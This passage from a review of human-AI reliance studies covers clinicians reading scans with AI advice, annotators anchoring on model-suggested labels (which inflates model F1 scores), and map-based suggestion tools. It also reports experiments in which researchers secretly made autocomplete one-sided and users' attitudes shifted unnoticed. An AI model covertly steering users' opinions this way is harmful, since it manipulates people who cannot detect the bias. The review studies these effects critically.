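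Expertise affected how doctors responded to the AI's stated confidence, which was chosen at random between 65% and 94%. When the AI was right, boxes helped non-radiologists only if its stated confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low. The researchers suggest that confident advice with a precise box swayed the non-radiologists, while the radiologists distrusted typical examples that came with low confidence. The researchers had also drawn tighter boxes when confidence was high, so the confidence number alone may not explain the pattern.

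### Recent reader studies

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Heatmaps and similar methods often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations that used examples or named medical features improved both opinions and decisions in several studies. Many of the studies are too small or too weakly designed to be conclusive.

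*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) is one of the stronger recent experiments on written explanations. It randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats.

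| | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases where the explanation was also wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant, and it was significantly larger than the other two.

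Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find the AI's errors. The last column does not support this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the answer that had almost no explanation. Part of the advantage came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, which could account for up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points between the two groups.

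The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the AI was right, but it was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The experiment is good evidence that reasoning and better answers together help, but weaker evidence that the explanation itself does. Radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, even though one led to much better diagnoses. GPT-4 alone did better than any of the groups.

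*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI that names the visible features behind its diagnosis and marks where they are. Each of 76 dermatologists judged 16 images, half showing melanomas and half showing harmless moles. They first judged the images with only the AI's diagnosis, then judged the same images in a later session with explanations added.

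With the explanations, the dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and moles they identified correctly, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The increase was significant, but 20 dermatologists did worse with the explanations and 22 showed no change. Everyone saw the explanations second, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the images again. An earlier study by the same group found that explanations increased dermatologists' trust and confidence without a significant gain in accuracy.

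In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read 912 images first without heatmaps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Seeing the images a second time could also explain part of the gain.

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists examined 115 slides of larynx tissue, once alone and once with an AI. The two readings were in random order and at least two weeks apart. The AI gave a diagnosis, a confidence score and a heatmap together, so the study measures their combined effect.

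The pathologists found 88.8% of invasive cancers with the AI and 82.7% without it. They missed the cancer in 35 of 312 readings of cancer slides, instead of about 54. But in five readings, pathologists who had found the cancer on their own missed it when the AI gave a wrong diagnosis. In all five, the screen showed that the AI's confidence was low.

### What reading sessions can and cannot show

In a reading session, researchers can give everyone the same cases and control how often the AI is wrong. They can then see which errors people accept, as they could with the missed cancers. In a hospital, it may take months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, and nobody records what the doctor would have decided without the AI.

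Study sessions are less informative about workload. Kayser and colleagues' participants spent 36.0 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with both text and a heatmap. Over 100 X-rays, that adds about 12 minutes. Study participants have time for this, and these participants also had a reason to take it, because they could double their pay by scoring in the top 20%. A busy doctor might skip the explanation or spend less time on the X-ray itself.

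Disease is also much rarer in most clinics than in these studies. In an invented example, an aid raises the share of melanomas that dermatologists find from 80% to 90%, but lowers the share of harmless moles they identify correctly from 85% to 80%.

| | Test: 500 melanomas, 500 moles | Clinic: 10 melanomas, 990 moles |
|---|---|---|
| Extra melanomas found | 50 | 1 |
| Extra false alarms | 25 | About 50 |
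| Change in accuracy | +2.5 points | −4.9 points |

The same aid raises accuracy in the test but lowers it in the clinic. Whether it is worth using depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Missing one melanoma may be worse than removing 50 harmless moles, but accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, and neither harms a patient in a reading session.

AI errors may also be rarer in practice than in these experiments, several of which used an AI that was wrong in 25% to 30% of cases. Doctors who use a system that seldom errs may check it less, as Trattner's theory predicts. A short session cannot show how their habits change over months, but records from routine work can, such as those from screening programmes that used computer marks on mammograms.

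### Are experts protected against wrong advice?

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

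| Correct ratings | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were better than the others at recognising wrong suggestions. They were not simply more sceptical of the AI, because they did just as well as the others when the suggestion was right. But experience protected them only partly, because their accuracy still fell by 37 points when the suggestion was wrong.

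The pathology study also suggests this, although eight people are too few to establish a pattern. When the AI missed a cancer, the specialists made less severe mistakes than their less experienced colleagues. One specialist rejected the AI's diagnosis of a mild abnormality and diagnosed a severe one, which was still wrong but closer to the truth. Two less experienced colleagues accepted AI diagnoses that were far from correct.

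Experts may also gain less from good advice. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), AI assistance raised the accuracy of junior residents from 75.8% to 78.9% and of senior residents from 76.1% to 80.4%. Consultants had less room to improve because they started at a higher level. Their accuracy went from 82.3% to 83.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

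Professional experience does not always mean better judgment. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. After a short lesson, both groups judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising effort instead of ability. GPT-4's advice, which was right 80% of the time, appeared alone or with highlighted words, a written explanation or both.

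| | Tutors | Online recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with the AI's answer only | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy with highlights and written explanation | 72.9% | 76.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted (answer only) | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Right answers rejected (answer only) | 20.6% | 13.4% |

The tutors accepted fewer wrong AI answers than the online recruits did, but also rejected more right ones. By the accuracy formula, their caution would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time. Without AI, the tutors were no better at the task than the recruits, so they had little reason to trust their own judgment more. Both groups would have done better by accepting every AI answer.

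Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. Written explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, while highlighting had no detectable effect on reliance. Participants spent about 6 or 7 seconds on each item with the answer alone and 10 to 13 seconds with either kind of explanation.

These results suggest that experts resist wrong advice only to the extent that they can judge the case better than the AI, and that a professional title or general scepticism is not enough. There is also little evidence that explanations strengthen this resistance. Chanda and colleagues found no link between dermatologists' years of experience and how much they gained from explanations, although their earlier study found that those with more experience of skin imaging gained more.

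How a system presents its advice may matter as much as the user's experience. The radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. They followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses when GPT-4 gave a single answer, but 80% when it gave a list of five. GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in the two formats, which may explain part of this gap. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses not on it.

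## Experiments on suggested labels and suggested wording

GPT-4's list of five diagnoses worked much like a suggestion feature, because radiologists could pick an item without producing a diagnosis of their own. Similarly, many people who label texts for research read a passage, see the labels a language model proposes, and keep or change them. The main concern is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Writers who use autocomplete face the same risk with wording, as do programmers who use code completion.

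### What suggested labels change

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested suggested labels with 410 people recruited online, who made over 7,000 annotations. Their main data set was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Community workers had drawn up 20 labels for these conversations, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", and annotators could apply as many as they thought fitted. In each version of the task, five people labelled every excerpt.

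One group saw only the excerpts. Three other groups also saw labels from GPT-4:

- as a list headed "Suggested tags"
- as the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- already highlighted among the answer options.

People took 54.3 seconds per excerpt without suggestions, 78.0 with the plain list, 78.8 with the list that named AI, and 66.2 with highlighted labels. But everyone who saw suggestions also had to answer an extra question about how good the suggestions were, which could explain some or all of the difference. The experiment therefore gives no sign that suggestions save time, but it does not show that they slow people down. The results were similar in a repeat with conversations from Boston (72.2 seconds without suggestions and 84.4 with the plain list).

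Suggestions can save time in simpler tasks. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's yes-or-no labels for emotions in short texts. The work took about 50% longer when the researchers hid the model's labels. A yes-or-no label may be quick to confirm, whereas Schroeder and colleagues' annotators had to read a list of suggestions and still answer seven questions about each excerpt.

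Annotators liked the suggestions, rating them 1.24 on average on a scale from 0 ("not helpful/accurate") to 2 ("overall helpful/accurate"). The three ways of showing them made no notable difference. In the New York task, people with suggestions also felt more confident and thought they understood the task and the community better. But annotators failed 11.6% of the test questions that the researchers had mixed in, with no detectable difference between the groups. These questions came from cases on which nearly everyone in a pilot test had agreed, so they could reveal careless annotators but not small changes in understanding.

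The suggestions had a large effect on the labels themselves. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also applied, by how many of the five had to agree.

| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| All five | 8% | 28% to 38% |

Full agreement was most common when the labels were already highlighted. Suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, a model with freely available weights, also raised the overlap, but to a lower level (65% with at least three annotators).

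These changes could affect a study's conclusions about which motives are common in a community. Without suggestions, annotators found four excerpts in which people said they had based their vaccine decision on data, making this the rarest of the personal motives. With the plain list of GPT-4's suggestions, they found 19, and the motive tied for second place.

The new labels were not necessarily worse. Annotators working alone agreed with one another only weakly or moderately, and they may have overlooked things that GPT-4 noticed. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes such cases in the labelling of speakers' attributes. In one, a language model picked out the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign of a vegetarian speaker after human annotators had missed it. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels for comparison, so they could measure how far people moved towards GPT-4 but not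 whether they were right to do so.

### How suggested labels inflate a model's score

Researchers often evaluate a model by comparing its labels with human ones. A common score is F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the model's labels that people also applied, and recall is the share of people's labels that the model also applied. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

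and a perfect match gives 1. Against the labels of annotators who had worked without suggestions, GPT-4 scored 0.47. Against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions as a plain list, it scored 0.79. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The models' own labels were identical in both comparisons.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a model and some annotators decide which of 100 excerpts express distrust of doctors.

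1. The annotators, working alone, apply the label to 20 excerpts. The model applies it to 30, including 12 of those 20.
2. A second group would make exactly the same choices if it worked alone, but it sees the model's labels. It would otherwise disagree with the model on 26 excerpts, of which 18 have only the model's label and 8 have only the annotators'.
3. The second group adds the label to 12 of the 18 because the model suggests it. It drops the label from 4 of the 8 because the model does not.
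4. The second group's labels now cover 20 + 12 − 4 = 28 excerpts, and the model's labels match 24 of them.

| | Annotators working alone | Annotators who saw the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts with the label | 20 | 28 |
| Of these, also labelled by the model | 12 | 24 |
| Precision | 12/30 = 40% | 24/30 = 80% |
| Recall | 12/20 = 60% | 24/28 = 86% |
| F1 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

The model gave the same answers both times, yet it seems to have improved greatly. The score would have stayed at 0.48 if the second group had ignored every suggestion, and would have been 1 if it had copied them all. Because the suggestions change the reviewers' judgments, having a person review every label does not solve the problem.

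The higher score could still be the more accurate one if the suggestions had mostly corrected people's oversights. To find out, researchers need judges who don't know where each label came from. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) used such judges in a study of two parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The five annotators were students with two months' training and long practice in the task.

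The annotators worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one person marked the grammar from scratch and a second reviewed the result. A third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. Reviewers had to delete a mark beside each word to approve it, so they could not approve a word by skipping it. Berzak and colleagues then scored both parsers against all three sets of labels. The table gives the share of words that each parser connected to the right word with the right grammatical relation.

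| Labels used for scoring | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Made from scratch by people | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well against labels that people had made from scratch, but each scored higher than the other against labels based on its own output. A developer comparing them could therefore make either parser score higher than the other by using it for the suggestions. Each parser also scored higher against labels based on the other's output than against labels made from scratch, because the two shared some errors.

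The fifth annotator then judged the disagreements without knowing the source of the labels, and preferred the labels made from scratch in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. This rose to between 74% and 85% when a reviewer had approved a label that only one parser had proposed. When both parsers had proposed the same label, the judgements were more evenly split. Some of the advantage may come from extra human work, since two people had handled the labels made from scratch and only one had handled each parser's output. That difference cannot explain why each parser scored higher than the other on the labels based on its own output.

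Modern language models may also share errors. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that these models agree more with one another than with human annotators. In the New York data, GPT-4 and Llama also matched each other better (F1 of 0.62) than either matched people working without suggestions. Labels made by people correcting one model's suggestions could therefore inflate other models' scores too.

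Showing people the model's labels may inflate agreement only slightly when they would mostly have agreed with the model anyway. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, agreement fell only slightly when the annotators could no longer see the model's labels, so the researchers kept the labels visible for another 160 texts to save time. But they based this decision on only two annotators and a first batch of 40 texts, and they were checking how reliable the model was, which is when inflated agreement matters most.

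### Catching planted errors

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports, a task with right answers. Each screen showed a value "according to the AI" for a particular year and type of emission, and participants judged whether it was correct. The researchers had actually written the values themselves. They knew the right answers from an earlier study with experts, and they modelled the wrong ones on errors that language models had made.

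All participants saw the same ten tables. In the first three, the suggested values were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. Only the remaining seven tables counted towards the results, and three of these had correct values and four had wrong ones. Beck and colleagues also varied at random whether people who rejected a value had to supply the correct one, and whether the most accurate 10% would receive a £0.75 bonus.

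How often people caught an error depended on what they needed to know:

- They caught 82% of misspelled values, such as those with two digits confused.
- They caught about 77% of values that were in the table but belonged to another year or type of emission.
- They caught only 31% of values that broke the rules for what to count, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

This fits Fok and Weld's argument that people benefit from advice they can check. Anyone can compare two numbers, but people needed some understanding of how companies report emissions to apply the rules. Lack of knowledge also led people to reject a good suggestion. In one table, the suggested value was right, but people had to know two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to see why, and only 21% judged it correctly.

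Having to supply the correct value made people reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and a further analysis that adjusted for people's characteristics found no difference. Beck and colleagues present the drop in rejections mainly as a problem, because people accepted more wrong suggestions. But the requirement may even help when a system is usually right, since people would reject fewer of its good suggestions. In this experiment, though, more than half of the suggestions that counted were wrong.

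The bonus, a small prize for the top tenth, had no detectable effect. Higher pay did reduce over-reliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but people there earned it for every correct maze, which is a stronger incentive. Payment also would not have taught people the reporting rules.

The first three suggestions also made no detectable difference to how people handled the next seven. If trust depended mainly on early experience, people who started with three errors should have become more suspicious. But they received no feedback, so those who missed the errors had no reason to trust the suggestions less.

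Attitudes to AI mattered more. About a week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong values and were less accurate, though sceptics rejected more correct values. These links remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task, but attitudes were not randomly assigned and could reflect other differences between participants.

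The sceptics' advantage depends partly on the suggestions' high error rate, and would shrink or reverse if the suggestions were nearly always right. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show whether either sceptics or enthusiasts would have done better alone.

### Suggestions that come after a first answer

Another study found much less copying. Wang, Karwankar and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis*, tested AI4OSN, a tool for collecting and analysing social media posts, with 18 people, half of whom had used social media data in research. Each participant chose a topic, collected posts from X and labelled about 29 of them as relevant or irrelevant. After labelling these posts, they wrote instructions for an AI labeller and looked at its suggestions, which came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

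On average, participants changed 16% of the labels on which they and the AI disagreed. The individual results imply that they changed about 44 of all 517 labels, or 9%, and six people changed none.

Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that participants stayed in control, but the suggestions may also have been poor. Participants' final labels still differed from the AI's in 52% of cases on average. With only two options, random labels would have matched them about as well. One person, who had collected posts about cars, disagreed with the AI on 93% of the labels, which is far worse than chance and suggests a fault in the instructions or the software. Another participant's instructions did not ask the AI to judge relevance. The researchers had no independent labels, so they could not tell whether people were right to keep their own answers.

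Fourteen of the 18 participants still called the tool helpful, accessible or effective. Opinions of the suggested labels were more mixed, as some participants found them quick and accurate and others found them unreliable. Participants' confidence in their labelling rose from 2.50 to 3.67 out of 5 during the session. Nearly all of this gain came from those new to social media research, whose average rose from 2.00 to 4.11. They had also just practised labelling by hand, so the increase may have had little to do with the AI.

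The order of the task probably contributed to the low rate of change. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators saw the suggestions before forming a view, whereas users of AI4OSN had already given an answer. But answering first does not always keep the rate so low. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their own answer in 32.7% of the cases where the AI disagreed, even though the AI was biased.

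### Suggested wording and the writer's opinions

A suggested phrase can influence both the text and the writer's views. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, which later work builds on. They asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others used an autocomplete tool based on GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Whenever a writer paused, the tool suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word.

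Independent judges, working without AI, then rated every sentence. People with the favourable tool were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical tool were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience explained some of the effect, which was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes. Overall, participants accepted no suggested words in 63% of their sentences and took only 11.5% of their sentences entirely from the suggestions.

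The tool also affected answers in a later survey. In the group that wrote without help, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who used the favourable tool. The effects were small, with a standardised mean difference of 0.22 for the favourable tool and 0.19 for the critical one.

Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the tool said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Among those who disagreed with it, 30% said so, and more than half still called the suggestions balanced. Those who disagreed were less likely to think the tool had influenced their argument (about 20%, against 34% of those who agreed).

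In this experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked about people's earlier views only after the writing task, when the tool might already have affected their answers. They also couldn't tell whether autocomplete was more persuasive than the same arguments on a page. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in two later experiments with 2,582 people in total, published in *Science Advances* in March as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

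*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment in detail. The 1,485 participants wrote about standardised tests in education. One group had no help, another used autocomplete that favoured such tests, and a third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the topic, mixed with other questions to hide the study's purpose.

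People who had used the autocomplete were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than people who had written alone. That is as if almost half of them had moved one step, for example from neutral to mild support. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the autocomplete's influence comes from leading people to include the AI's views in their own writing.

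Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted no suggested words. This seems to conflict with the previous conclusion, but writers can take an idea without taking the wording. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers adjusted for the suggested text that participants had accepted. Timing may matter too. An argument that appears each time a writer pauses is harder to ignore than a list at the start, so attention, rather than the act of writing, could explain some of the difference.

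The second experiment measured the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The attitudes of those who used biased autocomplete shifted towards the position it was biased towards, while the attitudes of those who wrote without it did not change. This is stronger evidence than a difference between groups measured only at the end, because it shows that individuals changed.

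Most people in these experiments thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the AI had influenced them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues therefore told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift.

Warnings have worked in a different setting. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, told participants in a medical task either how often the AI was right or how often it was wrong. Stressing the errors made people less likely to follow incorrect suggestions. The warning probably helped because people who know that an AI makes mistakes can look more closely at the case in front of them. When a writing tool is biased, there is no answer to check, and each argument it suggests may be reasonable on its own because the bias lies in which arguments it leaves out.

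Experiments have shown effects on attitudes only over a short period, and only with tools that researchers had deliberately made one-sided. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 86% of the complete sentences the tool suggested supported the intended side. Ordinary autocomplete is probably less consistently one-sided, so its effect on a single text should be smaller. But people may use it every day, and none of these experiments measured the effects of repeated use.

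### When taking a suggestion is sensible

Over-reliance usually means following the AI when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong emissions figure clearly fits this definition, because experts have established the right one. But there is no established right answer to whether a conversation expresses "Resilience, Connection, & Hope", another of the New York labels, so the definition does not apply. Whether an annotator should accept that suggestion depends on what the labels are for.

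If researchers want a set of definitions applied consistently, it may be sensible for annotators who understand the definitions less well to follow the model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models' agreement with human coders closely tracked the coders' agreement with one another. Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, agreed with the coders less. This suggests that some of Schroeder and colleagues' annotators, who were also crowd workers, may have improved their labels by accepting GPT-4's. Blind judges could have tested this, as they did for the parsers.

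When annotators accept suggested labels, researchers who want to know how people differ, for example in what they consider hateful, lose the information they need. The loss is hard to notice because researchers usually treat agreement between annotators as a sign of good labels. Five people who accept the same suggestion will agree perfectly, even if none of them would have chosen that label alone.

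Suggestions can make each annotator more accurate but the group's majority vote less accurate. Suppose five people answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority vote is wrong only about 16% of the time, because the others often outvote those who are mistaken. Now suppose all five accept every suggestion from a model that is wrong 20% of the time. Each person makes fewer errors than before, but the vote is now wrong 20% of the time because everyone makes the same errors.

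Accepting a suggested phrase is a reasonable way for writers to save effort when it expresses what they already meant to say. Jakesch and colleagues found that people accepted more suggestions when these matched their views, which suggests that many were saving effort in this way. Cases in which the tool changed someone's mind are harder to judge. A suggested argument may be a good one that the writer had overlooked, but writers can weigh it properly only if they know that the tool has been leaving out the other side. Asking them afterwards whether they stand by the text does not resolve this, because those whose opinions have shifted will say that they do.

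Annotation projects can avoid some of these problems by collecting people's own answers first. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators saw the model's labels only after making their initial judgments, and an expert then reviewed the disputed cases. Researchers can score the model fairly against the initial labels because it did not influence them. However, this method loses most of the time that suggestions might save, and the expert can still anchor on the model's label when settling a disagreement.

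## Studies of tools that combine an overview picture with suggestions

Some tools show a picture of a whole collection and suggest only which item to look at next, rather than a label or phrase that people can copy without looking at the item. Analysts use these tools to search large data sets, and raters use them to decide which outputs of an AI system to compare. Because the picture and the suggestions usually come together, it is often hard to tell which helped.

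### Finding relevant posts on a map

*Guided Data Discovery in Interactive Visualizations via Active Search* (Monadjemi, Ha and colleagues, 2020) tested suggestions on a map of a fictional city. The 123 participants had up to ten minutes to find posts about illness among 3,000 posts shown as dots. Of these participants, 49 chosen at random also saw ten suggested posts in orange, which changed each time they saved a post. Both groups had the same map, so the difference in their results shows what the suggestions added.

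| | Map only | Map with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant posts saved | 53.9 | 73.4 |
| Posts read per minute | 16.7 | 14.3 |
| Relevant share of posts read | 39% | 63% |
| Relevant share of posts saved | 77% | 82% |
| Different symptoms found | 16.1 | 15.6 |

People with suggestions read fewer posts but wasted less time on irrelevant ones. The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance.

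These figures leave out nine people who never saved a suggested post. The nine received suggestions about as good as everyone else's but trusted them less (3.3 out of 5, against 4.2). Excluding them means the comparison is not fully random. Even if all nine had done no better than the map-only group, the average for all 49 would still be about 70 relevant posts.

Ha and colleagues then tested whether explaining the suggestions would make people more willing to use them. They recruited 500 people and analysed the results of 392. Each map showed 2,000 posts, and about 36% were about illness in the easy version and 9% in the hard one. Suggestions came with a keyword, a confidence percentage, both or neither. People with suggestions again found more posts about illness than people without them.

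| | Easy map | Hard map |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of suggestions that people used | 50% | 57% |
| Accepted suggestions that were irrelevant | 1.45% | 2.97% |

Ha and colleagues conclude that people over-relied on the suggestions more when the task was hard. But the suggestions were also less accurate on the hard map, which could by itself explain the second row. Suppose a careful reader accepts 90% of relevant suggestions and 5% of irrelevant ones. If 80% of the suggestions are relevant, 1.4% of the accepted ones will be irrelevant. If only 65% are relevant, that rises to 2.9%, even though the reader is just as careful. People also had good reason to use suggestions more often on the hard map, since only about one dot in eleven was worth finding.

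Both error rates are low, probably because people could read a whole post by pointing at it. This may also be why the keyword and the percentage had no detectable effect on how often people used the suggestions, how many irrelevant ones they accepted or how much they trusted the system. Neither added much to what people could learn by reading the post. Ha and colleagues also suggest that trust was already too high to rise much. Overall, 71% of participants agreed that they had trusted the system.

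People trusted the system slightly more on the easy map, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. This result is weak because they used a one-sided test in the direction they had not predicted (p = 0.042), and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. People who trusted the system more also used more suggestions, but the correlations were only 0.31 on the easy map and 0.25 on the hard one, so trust explains less than a tenth of the variation in use.

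Ha and colleagues found no sign that suggestions narrowed people's searches. This was a risk because the system learns from the posts a person has already flagged, so it could keep returning similar ones. People with suggestions found a median of 16 different symptoms, compared with 14 for people without them, and the two groups searched similar parts of the city. The higher median doesn't show that suggestions made the search more varied, because people who flag more posts will usually come across more symptoms.

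### Who seems to be making the suggestion

In *Guidance Source Matters*, Narechania, Endert and Sinha (2025) tested whether people respond differently to the same suggestion depending on where they think it comes from. They asked 87 people to prepare a report on what drives a company's online sales. Participants could inspect 33 columns of customer data and had to select 5 to 15 of them.

Four groups could request up to ten suggested columns, one at a time. All four drew on the same seven relevant and three irrelevant columns, in random order. The researchers told one group that the suggestions came from an AI model, another that they came from an expert, and a third that they came from a group of analysts in their own organisation. The fourth group heard nothing about the source, and a fifth group worked without suggestions.

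| Median | AI | Expert | Analysts | No source named | No suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns selected | 9 | 9 | 7 | 10.5 | 6 |
| Suggestions requested | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | n/a |
| Regret at relying on them (1 to 7) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | n/a |

Suggestions with no named source significantly increased the number of columns people selected. People also selected significantly more when the suggestions supposedly came from an AI or an expert rather than from analysts. Narechania and colleagues treat a higher number as a sign that the suggestions were more useful. However, the task was to choose relevant columns, and a higher number does not show whether the extra ones were relevant.

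The researchers also conclude that people checked the AI's suggestions most. The AI group interacted with the suggested columns a median of 31 more times after receiving suggestions than before, compared with 14 for the expert group and 12.5 for the analyst group. But these totals cover all the suggestions a person requested, and the AI group requested more. Dividing the medians gives roughly six extra interactions per suggestion for the AI group and between four and five for the other two. Selecting a column also counted as an interaction, so the measure includes both checking suggestions and using them.

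The AI group's greater regret is harder to explain, since the suggestions were equally good on average. Perhaps people who requested more suggestions also saw more bad ones, as five requests would bring 1.5 irrelevant columns on average and three would bring 0.9. The finding is also uncertain, because each group had only 17 or 18 people and the difference between the AI and analyst groups was significant in one analysis (p = 0.02) but not in another (p = 0.08).

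### How comparisons train a model

The suggestions on the map helped people find what they wanted. When people give preference feedback, the suggestions should help the model learn, which may require choosing them differently. Monadjemi and colleagues showed this in a simulation with 50,000 posts, of which 1.3% were relevant. A program picked 250 posts using one of three rules, and the researchers measured what it found and how well a classifier trained on those posts could recognise others. They scored the classifier on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

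| Rule for picking posts | Relevant posts found | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.3 | 0.62 |
| Most likely to be relevant | 196.2 | 0.82 |
| Most uncertain | 63.8 | 0.84 |

Picking the posts most likely to be relevant was by far the best way to find relevant posts, but picking the most uncertain ones trained a slightly better classifier.

In training from preferences, a reward model learns from people's comparisons, as the first section explained. It gives each behaviour of an AI system, such as a simulated robot, a score, R, and predicts a person's choice between two behaviours from their scores:

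probability of preferring A to B = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that the person will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores so that the person's actual choices become as likely as possible. The robot then practises behaviours that earn high scores, and the person compares its new attempts.

A batch of 200 behaviours contains 19,900 possible pairs, so a person can judge only a small share of them, and the choice of pairs affects what the robot learns. Kompatscher and colleagues give the example of a robot that should walk but at first mostly falls over. If the person only says that standing is better than lying down, the robot will learn to stand still. It also needs less obvious comparisons, such as between crawling forward and lying still.

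A pair of options that is informative in theory is useless if the person cannot say which one they prefer. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) imagine a robot that must learn how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. To rule out half the possibilities, it asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but nobody can see the difference. They also prove that one popular selection rule gives its best possible score to a pair of identical movements.

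They propose choosing questions by how much the robot can expect to learn:

information gained = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's uncertainty about the answer

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to two answers, so its uncertainty is one bit. It gains that full bit if the person has a clear preference, but nothing if the person would be guessing, because the person's uncertainty is then also one bit. In simulations, robots learned faster with this rule, and users found its questions easier.

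### A tool for comparing groups of movements

The program that Kompatscher and colleagues built lets raters choose comparisons themselves and compare several movements at once. It works in five steps:

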